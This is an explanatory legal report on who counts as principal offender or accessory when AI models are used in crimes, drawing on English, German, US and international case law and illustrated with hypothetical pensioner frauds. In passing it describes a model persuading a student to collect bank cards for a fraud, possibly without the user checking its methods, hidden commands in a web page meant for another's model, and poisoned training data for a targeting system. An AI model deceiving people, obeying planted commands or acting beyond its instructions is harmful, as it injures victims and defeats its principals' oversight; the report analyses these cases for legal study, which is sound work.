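# Who is the principal offender when AI models are used to cause harm: users, models, deployers and developers

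## The roles criminal law gives to people who take part in a crime

Criminal law classifies the people who take part in a crime by what each of them did. A principal offender commits the crime, personally or by acting through somebody else, while an accessory intentionally helps or encourages a crime that somebody else commits. Judges developed these roles over several centuries in cases about highwaymen, poachers and burglars' lookouts, and prosecutors now have to apply them to crimes in which AI did some of the work.

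The AI is usually a model, a trained system that responds to instructions with text, speech, images or actions on a computer. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour. The deployer is the person or company that builds the model into a product or process and offers or runs it, and the user is the person who gives the deployed model its instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. If a model helps to empty somebody's bank account, the user, the deployer and the developer may each be a principal offender, an accessory or neither. According to Coco (2026), *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, the dominant view among international lawyers is that a machine cannot itself bear criminal responsibility, because it lacks the awareness that guilt requires and cannot suffer punishment.

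### Conduct and mental element

For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both conduct and a mental element. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls these *actus reus*, the wrongful act or omission, and *mens rea*, the state of mind that has to go with it. A diner who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat, believing it to be her own, has not committed theft because she lacks the mental element. A man who plans to steal a coat but never acts on the plan has not committed theft either, because there is no conduct.

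The state of mind a prosecutor must prove depends on the crime. It may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway) or, occasionally, negligence (failing to see a risk that a careful person would have seen). Most ordinary American offences require that the defendant acted "knowingly". According to Just Security, this means that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not necessarily that it was against the law. Deliberately avoiding those facts can count as knowing them.

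In fraud, the conduct is telling a lie, and the mental element is doing so dishonestly, in order to gain something or cause someone else a loss. A model can write the whole lie, but as the law stands it cannot have the mental element, so nobody is guilty of the fraud unless a human being has it.

### Principal offender, accessory and instigator

A fraud that involves no AI can illustrate these roles. Anna rings pensioners, tells them that she works in their bank's security department, and gets them to move their savings into a "safe account" that she controls. She is the principal offender. Boris, who draws up a list of elderly customers for her to ring, is an accessory. Anna had not planned to commit fraud until Clara talked her into it, so Clara is an instigator, someone who causes another person to decide to commit a crime.

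The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, the guidance for English prosecutors, defines a principal as someone who performs or causes the conduct of the offence with the required mental element. Every offence has at least one principal, though the police cannot always identify them. Two people who break into a house together and both steal from it are joint principals. If only one goes in while the other drives the car or keeps watch, knowing what is happening inside, the driver or lookout is an accessory. Someone who supplies a weapon for a robbery but stays at home is also an accessory.

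In *R v Jogee*, the leading English judgment on accessories, Hughes and Toulson (2016) call the actual perpetrator the principal "even if his role may be subordinate to that of others". A gang leader who orders a killing is therefore normally an accessory in English law, even if he deserves more blame than the teenager who fires the gun.

English law treats Clara as an accessory who encouraged the crime, but German law gives instigators a separate role. Section 26 of the German Criminal Code, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*, covers anyone who intentionally induces another person to intentionally commit an unlawful act. International criminal law also treats instigation as a separate role, and Coco notes that it requires a real influence on the other person's decision. Clara would not be an instigator there if Anna had already decided to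 commit the crime before Clara spoke to her.

### Guilt that depends on someone else's crime

An accessory's liability is derivative, meaning it depends on a crime that someone else commits. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law, illustrates this with a robbery in its 2007 report *Participating in Crime*. D and P agree to rob V, and D keeps watch while P walks up to V with a knife. If P robs V, D is guilty of robbery too and may receive the same sentence. If the police arrest P before he reaches V, D has done exactly the same thing, but there is no completed robbery, so prosecutors need a different charge against D.

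Hughes and Toulson explain why the accessory should answer for the full offence when it happens. Because he helped or encouraged it, he shares in both the physical act and the blame, even though he did not strike the blow himself.

These rules assume that the other party can commit a crime. Coco points out that if a fully autonomous system performs all of the harmful conduct, there is no crime for a human to have aided, because the machine cannot form the mental element. On Coco's view, a person who deliberately uses an AI system to do harm commits the crime directly, much as if he had pulled a trigger. He can only be guilty as a principal offender, because there is nobody whose accessory he could be. The common law has long reached a similar result through the doctrine of innocent agency, in which one person commits a crime through another who is without guilt.

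### Same punishment, different label

In several legal systems, whether someone is a principal or an accessory makes no formal difference to the penalty. Section 8 of the *Accessories and Abettors Act 1861* provides that anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence (broadly, one serious enough for trial by jury) is liable to be "tried, indicted, and punished as a principal offender". Hughes and Toulson read this as simplifying procedure without changing the substance of the law. It spares prosecutors some difficult questions of proof. If two men attacked a third together and nobody can say which of them used the knife, both can be guilty, provided that each took part as either principal or accessory. But the Crown Prosecution Service, drawing on older cases, says the jury should acquit both men if the evidence neither points to one of them nor shows that they were acting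 together.

Under the US federal rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), whoever aids or induces a federal offence is "punishable as a principal" (GovInfo, *Principals*). Subsection (b) extends this to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they or another person performed it directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that (b) allows a prosecution with only one guilty party, whereas (a) assumes there are two, and that both require a completed offence. The abridged version of that report says Congress abolished the old distinction between principals and accessories before the fact in 1909, and added subsection (b) in 1948 to make sure the law reached people who act entirely by commanding or duping others.

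Florida law even gives the helper the same name as the person who commits the crime. Under section 777.011 of its statutes, reproduced in Public.Law's *Principal in first degree*, a person who aids, counsels or hires another to commit an offence is "a principal in the first degree", whether or not he was at the scene. But jurors must apply a test to the helper that they would not apply to the person who committed the crime. The standard instruction, which the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2013) quote, tells them to convict the helper only if he had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done and did or said something that was meant to, and did, bring about or assist it.

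German law also distinguishes between the roles at sentencing. An instigator faces the same range of punishment as a principal offender, but section 27 of the Criminal Code requires a reduced sentence for someone who only helped.

Other countries have tried to avoid sorting participants into different roles. Stewart (2016), in *The Strangely Familiar History of the Unitary Theory of Perpetration*, traces how Norway, Denmark, Italy, Austria and Brazil each adopted a single legal standard for everyone who takes part in a crime. The idea comes from nineteenth-century thinking about causation. If a death required both the murderer and the man who supplied the weapon, the two are equal as causes. In 1828, the German professor Christoph Stübel accepted that equality but doubted that it had to produce equal sentences. This made it possible to find everyone responsible first and distinguish between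 them at sentencing. Stewart would like international courts to adopt a similar standard that requires only a causal contribution and the mental element of the crime. He also warns that his account is historical, and that enthusiasm for the approach has probably faded in at least one of the five countries. Scholars still commonly contrast Italy with Germany, as Lanza (2021) does in *Indirect Perpetration and ›Organisationsherrschaftslehre‹*.

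Stübel's point about causes is hard to fault, but it is of limited use for AI. A developer is a cause of every crime that someone could not have committed without its model. Under a single standard, courts would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the mental element to separate the guilty from the innocent.

### What the label still decides

Even when a principal and an accessory face the same sentence, a prosecutor has to prove different things about each. The accessory is sometimes harder to convict. For certain English sexual offences against children under 13, the Crown Prosecution Service says the prosecution must show that the accessory knew the child's age, but need not show that the principal did. On causation, the prosecution has less to prove against the accessory. Hughes and Toulson hold that an accessory's help or encouragement need not have made any difference to the outcome,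 whereas a principal must have performed the conduct or caused it.

The label also determines whose intent counts. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of D2, who encourages D1 to take somebody's bicycle without permission and return it later. D1 instead keeps it. D1 is guilty of theft because he meant to deprive the owner of it permanently. D2 is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking, since he never encouraged anyone to act with that intention. If D2 had taken the bicycle himself, a court would have considered only his own intention.

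The distinction between principal and accessory also affects when an attempt begins. A principal offender can be liable for an attempt once his own steps towards the crime go beyond preparation. An accessory becomes liable as an accessory only when the principal commits or attempts the offence. English prosecutors can fill much of this gap by charging conspiracy or the separate offences of assisting and encouraging crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Those offences grew out of Law Commission proposals. The Commission also proposed rewriting the law of accessories. According to its *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime*, the government accepted those proposals but will not implement them, so the law of accessories remains largely the work of judges.

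Germany fills less of the gap, because section 30 of its code, also in translation in the University of Nottingham's *Abetting*, punishes a failed attempt to instigate a crime only if the crime is a felony, and then with a reduced sentence. A felony in German law carries a minimum of one year in prison, which ordinary fraud does not. The section therefore doesn't cover somebody who fails to talk a friend into an ordinary fraud, although somebody who begins the same fraud himself is guilty of an attempt.

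Suppose a user instructs a model to defraud some pensioners, and the police seize his laptop before the model has called any of them. If he can be a principal offender, the court can ask whether sending the instructions was already an attempt. But if he could only be an accessory, his liability would depend on the model committing a crime, which it cannot do.

### The other meaning of "principal"

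Economists and commercial lawyers use "principal" differently, to mean the party on whose behalf an agent acts. A homeowner, for example, is the principal of her estate agent. AI companies have adopted this usage. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, uses the term for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the deployers it calls operators, and users.

Anthropic uses "principal" to mean someone whose instructions Claude is meant to follow, which differs from the term's meaning in criminal law. A user who asks Claude for a soup recipe is a principal in Anthropic's sense but has committed no offence. A thief who hides commands in a web page, hoping that somebody else's model will obey them, is not one of that model's principals, though he may well be the principal offender in any resulting theft. From here on, this report uses "principal" only in the criminal-law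 sense and calls whoever gives an agent its instructions the "instructing party".

### A fraud on pensioners, in three versions

Anna's fraud can now take on a model, in three different places.

In the ordered fraud, a user takes Anna's role but makes no calls himself. He tells a model to find two hundred pensioners, call them in a synthetic voice, pose as their bank and get them to transfer their savings to his account. The model does all of this. No other person knows about the plan, and the company that runs the model offers it to the public for ordinary office work. In a milder variant, the user asks the model only for a convincing script and makes the calls himself.

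In the recruited courier case, a model writes to a student who is looking for casual work and persuades him to carry out part of a fraud by collecting bank cards from elderly customers at their front doors. The student may believe that he is working for the bank, he may have doubts and prefer not to ask, or he may understand perfectly well and let the model persuade him anyway. A fraudster may have told the model to recruit somebody, or a user may have told it to raise money by lawful means and not checked how it did so.

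In the fraud service, a deployer uses a developer's model to build a product designed for fraud. The product always impersonates a bank, and it comes with a choice of reassuring voices and a list of customers over seventy. The deployer rents it out by the month to people who want to commit fraud. He makes no calls himself and may never learn any victim's name. The developer has supplied the same model to thousands of other businesses, most of which use it for tasks such as answering questions about parcels.

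## Committing a crime through another person

Suppose Anna doesn't ring the pensioners herself but hires a student, who thinks he is working for the bank and reads out what she has written. The student tells the lies without being dishonest, and Anna is dishonest but never speaks to a victim, so neither of them alone meets the definition of fraud. The law treats Anna as having committed the fraud through the student, which makes her the principal offender. Common-law courts mostly apply this rule only when the person in the student's position is innocent. German courts and the International Criminal Court also apply it in some cases where that person is guilty too, and scholars still argue about whether they should.

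### Innocent agency at common law

The common law calls the student an innocent agent. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother had not expected the child to be involved, but the judges still held her guilty of murder because she had intended the poison to kill the baby and nobody who handled it after her understood what it was.

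The American Law Institute included the rule in its Model Penal Code of 1962, a model statute that many US states have drawn on. Under § 2.06(2)(a), a person is legally accountable for another person's conduct if "he causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" and has the mental element the offence requires. The student is innocent in this sense. A small child, or an adult with a severe mental illness, may be irresponsible. The federal rule on wilfully causing an act, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), has much the same effect.

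*Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, shows how differently the law can treat a person who acts through an innocent agent and a person who helps him. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. Archer advised him to use poison and supplied it. Saunders gave it to his wife in a roasted apple, and she ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders remarked that apples were not good for small children, but he let her eat it rather than give himself away, and she died. The judges held Saunders guilty of murder because he had meant to kill with the poison, even though his unsuspecting wife had handed it to a different victim. Archer was not an accessory to the murder, since he had agreed to assist only in killing the wife. Later writers have often reasoned that Saunders made a new decision when he watched his daughter eat the poison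 without stopping her, and that Archer had no part in that decision.

The Court of Appeal extended the idea in *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak terrorised his wife into having intercourse with his friend Cogan. The jury found that Cogan believed she consented but had no reasonable grounds for that belief. Under the law of the time, an honest belief was a defence even if it was unreasonable, so the court quashed Cogan's conviction for rape. It upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting, and added that the prosecution could have charged him as a principal offender because he had used Cogan's body as the instrument for the physical act.

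At the time, a husband could not, as a general rule, be guilty of raping his own wife, but the court refused to extend that immunity to a husband who used another man. The outcome is easy to accept, but the reasoning is awkward. Murder is easy to commit through somebody else because it only requires that the defendant cause a death, whereas rape consists of a particular bodily act, which the Sexual Offences Act 2003 now defines as something the defendant does with his own body. A court today would probably find it safer to convict Leak for procuring the act than to treat Cogan's body as his.

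### Control over the act

Section 25 of the German Criminal Code is a general provision for these cases, covering anyone who commits an offence himself or "through another". Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, an article for law students, explains that the legislature deliberately left open when somebody acts "through another". Most of the answer comes from the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin, who held that the principal offender is whoever controls the act. Roxin identified three ways to control an act through another person: knowing more than he does, coercing him, and commanding an organisation that will carry out the order whoever receives it.

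According to Koch, nobody can commit a crime through another person if he could not have committed it directly, a limit that would have troubled the judges in *Cogan and Leak*. For example, only a judge can commit the German offence of perverting the law, so a man who threatens a judge with death to get a false verdict is an instigator rather than a principal.

Control through superior knowledge is the most common kind. In Koch's basic example, a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison, tells her it is a painkiller, and asks her to inject a patient. The nurse does not intend to kill, but the doctor knows what the injection will do, so he commits the killing through her.

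The executor may also know what he is doing and be wrong only about the law. Koch imagines a professor of criminal law who, disturbed by a noisy child next door, falsely assures the father that he is entitled to beat the boy. A layman may rely on a criminal law professor's advice about this, so the father's mistake is unavoidable and he is not guilty, and the professor has committed the assault through him.

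If a witness lies and the judges imprison an innocent man as a result, most German writers say that the witness has unlawfully imprisoned him through the judges, who acted lawfully on the evidence they had. Koch disagrees, arguing that a criminal court has a duty to find out the truth and weighs the evidence freely, so the liar influences its decision without controlling it. He would say that someone who tricks a police officer into making an arrest does commit the crime through the officer, because the officer has no comparable duty to investigate first.

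A person who lies to get someone else to commit a crime does not always control the crime. *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*, Hefendehl's lecture notes from Freiburg, gives the example of a man who gets another to beat up a third by falsely telling him that the third is having an affair with his wife. The attacker is wrong about his reason for the beating, but he knows that he is beating someone and decides to do it, so he controls the act and the liar is an instigator.

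### The victim as instrument

In the Sirius case, which the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided in 1983, the instrument was also the victim. A man persuaded a credulous woman that he came from the planet Sirius and that she could reach a higher stage of existence by leaving her body for a new one that was waiting for her. He told her to insure her life and name him as beneficiary, so that she would have money in her new life. On his advice, she then tried to electrocute herself in the bath, but survived because of a technical fault.

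The BGH held him guilty of attempting to murder the woman through her own act. Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so he could not be guilty of instigating it and could be liable only as a principal offender. Koch explains that he was a principal offender because the woman did not know she would be killing herself. She expected to go on living on earth in a better body.

Koch contrasts this with a doctor who falsely tells his mistress's husband that he has terminal cancer, foreseeing that the husband will take his own life. Koch thinks the lie affects only the husband's motive, since he knows his act will kill him, and so the doctor goes unpunished. Koch finds this result uncomfortable enough to suggest a new offence. Other scholars would convict the doctor of the killing because they think a decision based on such a lie is not voluntary.

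A more recent ruling brings German law closer to those scholars' view. In August 2025 the BGH (2025) upheld a three-year sentence for a retired physician who had helped a 37-year-old woman with severe depression to die. In the weeks before her death she had gone back and forth between wanting to live and wanting to die, sometimes within a day. She was afraid that a second attempt would fail like her first, so he falsely assured her that he would step in if necessary. She took the last step herself. The court held that he had killed her through her own act, because she had not decided freely and he had at least recognised and accepted that possibility. In finding that her decision was not free, it relied on her illness, her wavering and his false assurance.

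So a person can be an instrument against herself even if she knows she will die. The ruling does not settle what would happen to Koch's lying doctor, whose victim was not ill. But the court said that deception may rule out a free decision if it is apt to impair reflection. That is hard to reconcile with treating every lie about motive as harmless.

### Coercion

If a man holds a pistol to another's head and makes him throw a stone through a neighbour's window, Koch treats the man with the pistol as the principal offender because he has imposed his will on the thrower. The thrower knows what he is doing, and his act is still wrongful under German law, but he is excused because his life is in danger.

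Writers disagree about how much pressure gives one person control over another's crime. Koch's test case is a man who tells his lover that he will leave her unless she kills her husband, which she does. Some writers say that any unlawful threat can give control, since the person making it has actual power over the other, whether or not the law expects the other to resist. Koch, with the majority, treats the person applying the pressure as a principal offender only if the Code would excuse the executor because of it. Otherwise, the executor has made her own decision to kill, and the person who pressured her is an instigator.

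The same distinction applies by analogy when people are forced to hurt themselves. A master butcher who forces his apprentice at knifepoint to eat uncleaned gut, making him vomit, injures him through the apprentice's own act. If the butcher had only threatened to sack him, he would be guilty of the lesser offence of coercion.

### Where control runs out

Under German law, a person who gets someone who cannot be guilty to commit a crime is not always a principal offender. In 2008 Koch reported the opposite as the prevailing view for children under fourteen, who are below the German age of criminal responsibility. The BGH rejected that view in 2023, in a case that Eisele (2024) discusses in *Strafrecht AT*. A man told his eleven-year-old nephew to kill the boy's mother, who had fled from her husband to a women's refuge. The boy was to fetch a sharp knife from the kitchen one evening when she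 was asleep. The uncle pointed out that a child could not go to prison for it, and promised him sweets and a motorbike. The boy pretended to agree and later told his mother.

The judges accepted that a child usually lacks the maturity needed for control, but they looked at the facts of the case. The uncle did not doubt that the boy understood how wrong it was to kill his mother, and he did not try to disguise it. He left the time and details to the boy, who was to act in a place that the uncle did not know and could not influence. The uncle therefore did not control the act, and his offence was attempted instigation of murder.

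The ruling also deals with when an attempt begins. Some scholars say it begins as soon as the person behind starts to influence the instrument, and others say it begins only when the instrument is about to act. The BGH takes a middle position, that an attempt normally begins once the person behind has finished influencing the instrument and lets him go, expecting him to act soon. The uncle had not reached that point, because it was unclear when, or whether, the boy would act. Eisele points out that, oddly, the uncle would have gone free if he had been an indirect perpetrator, because the German rule on failed instigation does not cover failed indirect perpetration. Eisele suspects that this may have been one reason the court was unwilling to call the uncle an indirect perpetrator.

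Control can also fail because the instrument makes a mistake. Hefendehl describes a doctor who wants to kill the patient in room 1 and gives a short-sighted nurse a poisoned syringe for him. The nurse goes into room 7 by mistake and kills somebody else. Some argue that the doctor is guilty of the completed killing because he set out to kill a human being and one died. Those who disagree compare the nurse to a bullet that misses. For most writers, the answer depends on who had the job of picking out the victim. If the doctor had left that to the nurse, he would be responsible for the nurse's mistake. But he named the room, so on this view he is guilty of attempting to murder the patient he meant to kill and of negligently killing the other. The judges who convicted Saunders were stricter, though Saunders, unlike the doctor, had a chance to prevent the death, by stopping his daughter from eating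 the apple.

### Commanding an organisation

Roxin developed his third source of control in a 1963 essay, with the Nazi "desk perpetrators" in mind. German courts at the time asked whether a defendant had wanted the crime as his own, so they often found that men who had organised mass murder were only helpers. Koch gives the example of a former SS general, Himmler's liaison officer at Hitler's headquarters, who arranged the trains that took 300,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to their deaths at Treblinka. He knew they would be killed, but the BGH classed him as an accessory who had given Himmler subordinate help.

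According to Roxin, a man in that position controls the act if he has authority to give orders within a hierarchical apparatus, the people who carry them out are replaceable, and the apparatus operates outside the law. He does not need to deceive or threaten anyone to be sure that his order will be carried out, because if one man refuses, another will do it.

The BGH took up the idea in 1994, in a case against members of East Germany's National Defence Council. The council's decisions were the basis for standing orders at the border to stop people from escaping by any means, including killing them. In February 1989 a guard shot dead a young man who was trying to climb the wall into West Berlin. The court held the council members guilty as principal offenders who had killed through the guards. Hefendehl reports that this result did not depend on whether the guard was fully responsible himself.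 The judges reasoned that the men at the top had used organisational structures in which their contribution set off regular procedures.

That formula is broader than Roxin's. Koch says the judges deliberately left out Roxin's requirements of replaceability and lawlessness so that they could use the doctrine against company managers, and they soon did. Hefendehl describes a businessman who controlled a timber company from behind the scenes and kept it trading after it became insolvent. Its formal manager, a former warehouse worker, placed 35 orders that the company never paid for. Nobody could establish whether the manager knew about the insolvency. If he did not, the businessman had committed fraud through an ignorant instrument, but even if the manager did know, the court could still convict the businessman because he controlled the organisation.

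Roxin opposes this use of his theory. He argues that employees of a business that generally obeys the law can be expected to refuse an unlawful order, so the boss cannot count on their obedience. Hefendehl replies that it is easier to get an employee to commit a property offence than a shooting, particularly when jobs are scarce. Hefendehl may be right, but his argument weakens the doctrine, because if ordinary fear of dismissal is enough, a manager has "control" over staff who would count as free to refuse under the coercion cases.

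### The perpetrator behind the perpetrator

The case of the border guards raises the main dispute, which is whether someone can commit a crime through a person who is himself fully guilty of it. German lawyers call someone who does this the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator". In the Cat King case of 1988, the BGH accepted for the first time that there could be such a perpetrator.

According to Hefendehl's notes, a woman used acting tricks and mystical rituals to convince a suggestible police officer who loved her that a being called the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and was threatening the world. When she learned that a former boyfriend had married, she told the officer that the Cat King demanded the new wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people. He realised that this would be murder and looked for a way out, citing the Fifth Commandment.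 She told him that the ban on killing did not apply to them because they had a divine mission. He stabbed the wife in her flower shop, and she survived.

The officer was guilty of an attempted killing. He believed that he was allowed to sacrifice one life to save millions, but he could have found out otherwise, for instance by asking a priest. His mistake about the law was therefore avoidable and at most reduced his sentence. The BGH still held the woman guilty as an indirect perpetrator. Everyone would have agreed that she was one if his mistake had been unavoidable. But a person who makes an avoidable mistake is just as unaware, when he acts, that he is doing wrong, so the fact that the officer could have known better did not reduce her control.

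Critics of the ruling rely on the responsibility principle, which holds that a person who is responsible for his own crime cannot be someone else's instrument. They argue that the law cannot hold the officer responsible for the decision and also treat it as the woman's. She should be guilty as an instigator, and little would be lost because German law gives instigators the same range of punishment as principals. They also fear that courts will no longer be able to distinguish principals from accessories if they go by how much influence a person had.

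Defenders of the BGH reply that responsibility differs from control. The officer's guilt depends on what the law could expect of him, while the woman's role depends on who was directing events. They also have an argument about organisations, which I find clearest in Hefendehl's notes. An instigator has to approach somebody, win him over and hope that he goes through with it, whereas the man at the desk gives an order and can replace anyone who refuses. If the chain of command is long enough, he may never communicate with the killer, and then instigation may not fit either.

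The responsibility principle is hardest to defend in a case Koch discusses. A man knows that a killer is lying in wait for him and sends one of his own enemies to the spot. In the dusk, the killer mistakes the enemy for the man and shoots him. The killer is fully guilty, since he meant to kill the person in front of him. The man who sent the victim cannot be an instigator, because the killer had already decided to kill. Some writers doubt that he even helped, because he frustrated the killer's actual plan. Koch would convict him as a helper at most.

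The principle looks much stronger where somebody persuades a man to destroy another person's Kandinsky by telling him that it is worthless. The man knows that he is damaging property and is mistaken only about how much damage he is doing. The liar is clearly an instigator, and a judge can take his superior knowledge into account at sentencing. Koch reports that most scholars favour indirect perpetration in both cases, while Hefendehl, writing more than a decade later, reports that most reject it.

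In *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung*, Gründel (2026) tries to remove the puzzle by arguing that courts should stop attributing the instrument's act to the person behind and look at what that person did himself. On this view, he caused the result, and the only question is whether somebody else's responsible decision came in between and relieved him of responsibility for it. Gründel points out that the usual approach, taken literally, would make a man who is shot while breathing an instrument against himself, because the movement of his chest slightly affected where the bullet went in, though nobody would call him that. His account makes a guilty executor less of a paradox, but it still relies on factual control to decide whether the person behind remains responsible, so much of the old argument remains.

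The exception seems easiest to justify for organisations, because the person in command may not have needed to persuade anyone. It is hardest to justify in the Kandinsky case, because the word "instigator" fully describes what the liar did.

### The Rome Statute and Katanga

Article 25(3)(a) of the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court covers a person who commits a crime through another "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco traces the doctrine to German law and says that it covers people who act through an innocent agent, a responsible individual or a hierarchical apparatus of power. Whether a machine could be that "other person" is a separate question.

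The court first explored the doctrine in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader charged over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. In 2008 the pre-trial judges accepted that a leader could commit crimes through an organisation whose members would obey his orders almost automatically, and sent the case to trial on that basis. In 2014 the majority of the trial judges found no proof that the militia was such an organisation or that Katanga had the necessary control over it. They instead convicted him as an accessory for contributing to crimes by a group with a common purpose, and he was sentenced to twelve years in prison.

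Katanga's title and influence were therefore not enough. In a related case in 2012, Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert made the more basic objection that the statute refers to acting through another person, and an organisation is not a person. The court has not adopted her view. In 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, partly for crimes he had committed through his soldiers.

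### A test in three steps

These systems disagree about guilty executors, but the same questions will sort most cases.

1. Who carried out the conduct of the offence? Koch advises students to start with the person closest to the harm. In Anna's fraud that is the student, who made the calls.

2. What did that person lack? He may not have known a fact that made his conduct criminal, or he may have been unable to understand that it was wrong, or somebody may have left him no real choice. A mistaken reason for acting is not normally enough. The student lacks the knowledge that he is working for a fraudster. If he sees through the story and carries on for the money, he lacks nothing and is a principal offender himself. An English court would then ask whether Anna was a joint principal or an accessory. A German or international court could also ask whether she commanded an organisation that would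 have made the calls without him.

3. Who knew of the lack and used it? That person must have the mental element of the crime and must also know the facts that give him control. Hefendehl imagines a doctor who hands a nurse a poisoned syringe with a conspiratorial look. The nurse takes it for flirtation and gives the injection in good faith. The doctor had control without realising it, so she is guilty only of attempted instigation. If instead she thinks the nurse suspects nothing, but the nurse has watched her draw up the poison and injects it anyway, the doctor has only attempted to kill through another. Anna passes this step because she knows exactly what the student does not. The owner of the office where he makes his calls may have made the fraud possible, but if he has no idea what is going on, he has not committed it through anyone.

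## Whether a model can stand in the place of that other person

Suppose Anna uses a model instead of the student to ring the pensioners, as the user does in the ordered fraud. The second step of the three-step test, identifying what the person who carried out the conduct lacked, is then hard to apply because no person carried it out. Nearly all lawyers accept that the user is guilty, but they disagree about why. The reason matters when the crime fails, when the model does more than the user asked, or when other people helped.

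### Tool, innocent agent or participant

One view is that the model is a tool, like a recorded message, and that existing law already covers its use. The user commits the fraud himself, and the prosecution has to prove that he sent the instruction and what he meant to happen. Anyone who knowingly helped him can be his accessory.

Another view puts the model in the student's place, as an innocent agent. The user is still a principal offender, but he now acts through another, so the law has to accept that a model can fill that role. The Model Penal Code's rule doesn't fit a model, because it covers causing an innocent or irresponsible "person" to act. The US federal rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), is easier to apply because its wording does not require that a person perform the criminal act. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites both rules when it calls AI the "quintessential" innocent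 agent.

The model might also count as a participant and be guilty of the fraud itself. It would then need to have the mental element of the offence, and the law would need a way to punish it. The user would normally be an instigator in German law and an accessory in English law. His guilt would depend on the model's, which is odd because he was the only person who wanted the pensioners' money.

### Why "another" means a human being

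Teichmann (2026), in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, asks whether a hijacked computer can be "another" under section 25 of the German Criminal Code. Attackers often flood a target with traffic from botnets, which are networks of computers they have secretly taken over. The attacker might seem to act through these machines as a poisoner acts through a deceived nurse.

Teichmann rejects this, starting with the wording. German lawyers generally read "another" as another human being, and the constitution bars courts from extending a criminal provision by analogy to convict someone. The Code also distinguishes between committing an offence oneself and committing it through another. If a machine counted as "another", using a tool would fall into the second category, though it belongs in the first.

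Teichmann also argues that a bot lacks the kind of defect that indirect perpetration depends on, because it is never mistaken or under threat and has no legal duties to break. Someone who sends a command across a network is still acting himself, whatever the distance. Teichmann does not accept that a botnet is an organisation of the kind Roxin had in mind, because the doctrine is about control over people, even though a program may run as reliably as a chain of command.

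The ordinary rules still apply when there is a human in the chain. An attacker who tricks an employee into running a script that deletes data may commit the offence through the employee. In the recruited courier case, "another" can be a student who believes he is working for the bank, but not the model that wrote to him.

The Rome Statute refers even more explicitly to "another person", regardless of whether that person is criminally responsible. Coco accepts that the "regardless" clause might seem to cover a weapon that cannot be responsible for anything, and several scholars have argued for treating AI systems this way. But he objects that an AI system is not a person, or at least not yet. He writes that it "is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument", so he would call the human a direct perpetrator.

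In one of Coco's examples, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces suspect nothing and use the system, which strikes civilian areas. Coco treats the specialist as a direct perpetrator, assuming that corrupting the data counts as an attack. But the specialist could equally be acting through the enemy's soldiers, who are people and don't know what he knows. That would make him an indirect perpetrator. Coco thinks it matters little which he is, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

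Teichmann writes mostly about scripts and botnets, and his description of a bot as something that executes commands without deciding anything fits a present-day model less well. A model works out how to do a task, may refuse, and may respond differently if the user tells it a false story, such as claiming to be testing the bank's security. In these respects it is more like the nurse than the syringe. The argument from the wording still holds, because a model that responds to a false story is not a human being. Teichmann expects the temptation to treat adaptive systems as near-persons to grow, but he wants courts to treat their autonomy as a question of intent and causation.

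### Hallevy's innocent machine

Much of the debate about AI and criminal law goes back to Gabriel Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposed three models of liability. In the first, "perpetration via another", the machine is an innocent agent, comparable to a child, and the principal offender is its programmer or user. For example, a programmer might write software that makes a robot burn down a factory at night, or an owner might order a household robot to attack intruders. The second model covers people who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they built or used. In the third, the machine itself is liable.

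Hallevy compared the household robot to a dog whose owner orders it to attack. This comparison fits poorly with calling the robot an innocent agent, since lawyers usually treat a dog in that position as a weapon. He treated the robot as more than a tool because a dog, unlike a screwdriver, can carry out an order. In his examples the label makes little difference, because the programmer or owner is guilty on either view.

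Hallevy did not think the first model suited a machine that decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience. He came closer to holding a machine guilty the more capable it was, whereas Teichmann thinks that greater autonomy makes it more important to keep calling the machine a tool.

### Where the choice changes the result

Ordinary fraud in German law requires a human being who is deceived. That requirement is met if the user's model talks a pensioner into making a transfer. If the model instead gets the bank's customer-service model to release the money, no human is deceived, and prosecutors need the separate offence of computer fraud in section 263a. Teichmann applies that offence to people who use scripts to make automated transactions or try stolen passwords in bulk, and treats them as direct perpetrators. If courts accepted that a model could be a deceived person,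 tricking the bank's model would be ordinary fraud. English law largely avoids the problem, because under the Fraud Act 2006 a false statement submitted to a machine can count as a false representation.

The classification also affects when an attempt begins. Under the BGH's rule for indirect perpetrators, a user whose instrument was a model might be guilty of an attempt as soon as he had given it instructions and set it running. Teichmann thinks this makes no sense for software, which makes no human decision to act, and he would look instead at how close the danger is. Setting up a botnet is only preparation, and the attempt begins when the attacker starts flooding a particular target. With ransomware, it begins when the program starts to encrypt the victim's files, or at an earlier step that leads directly to encryption.

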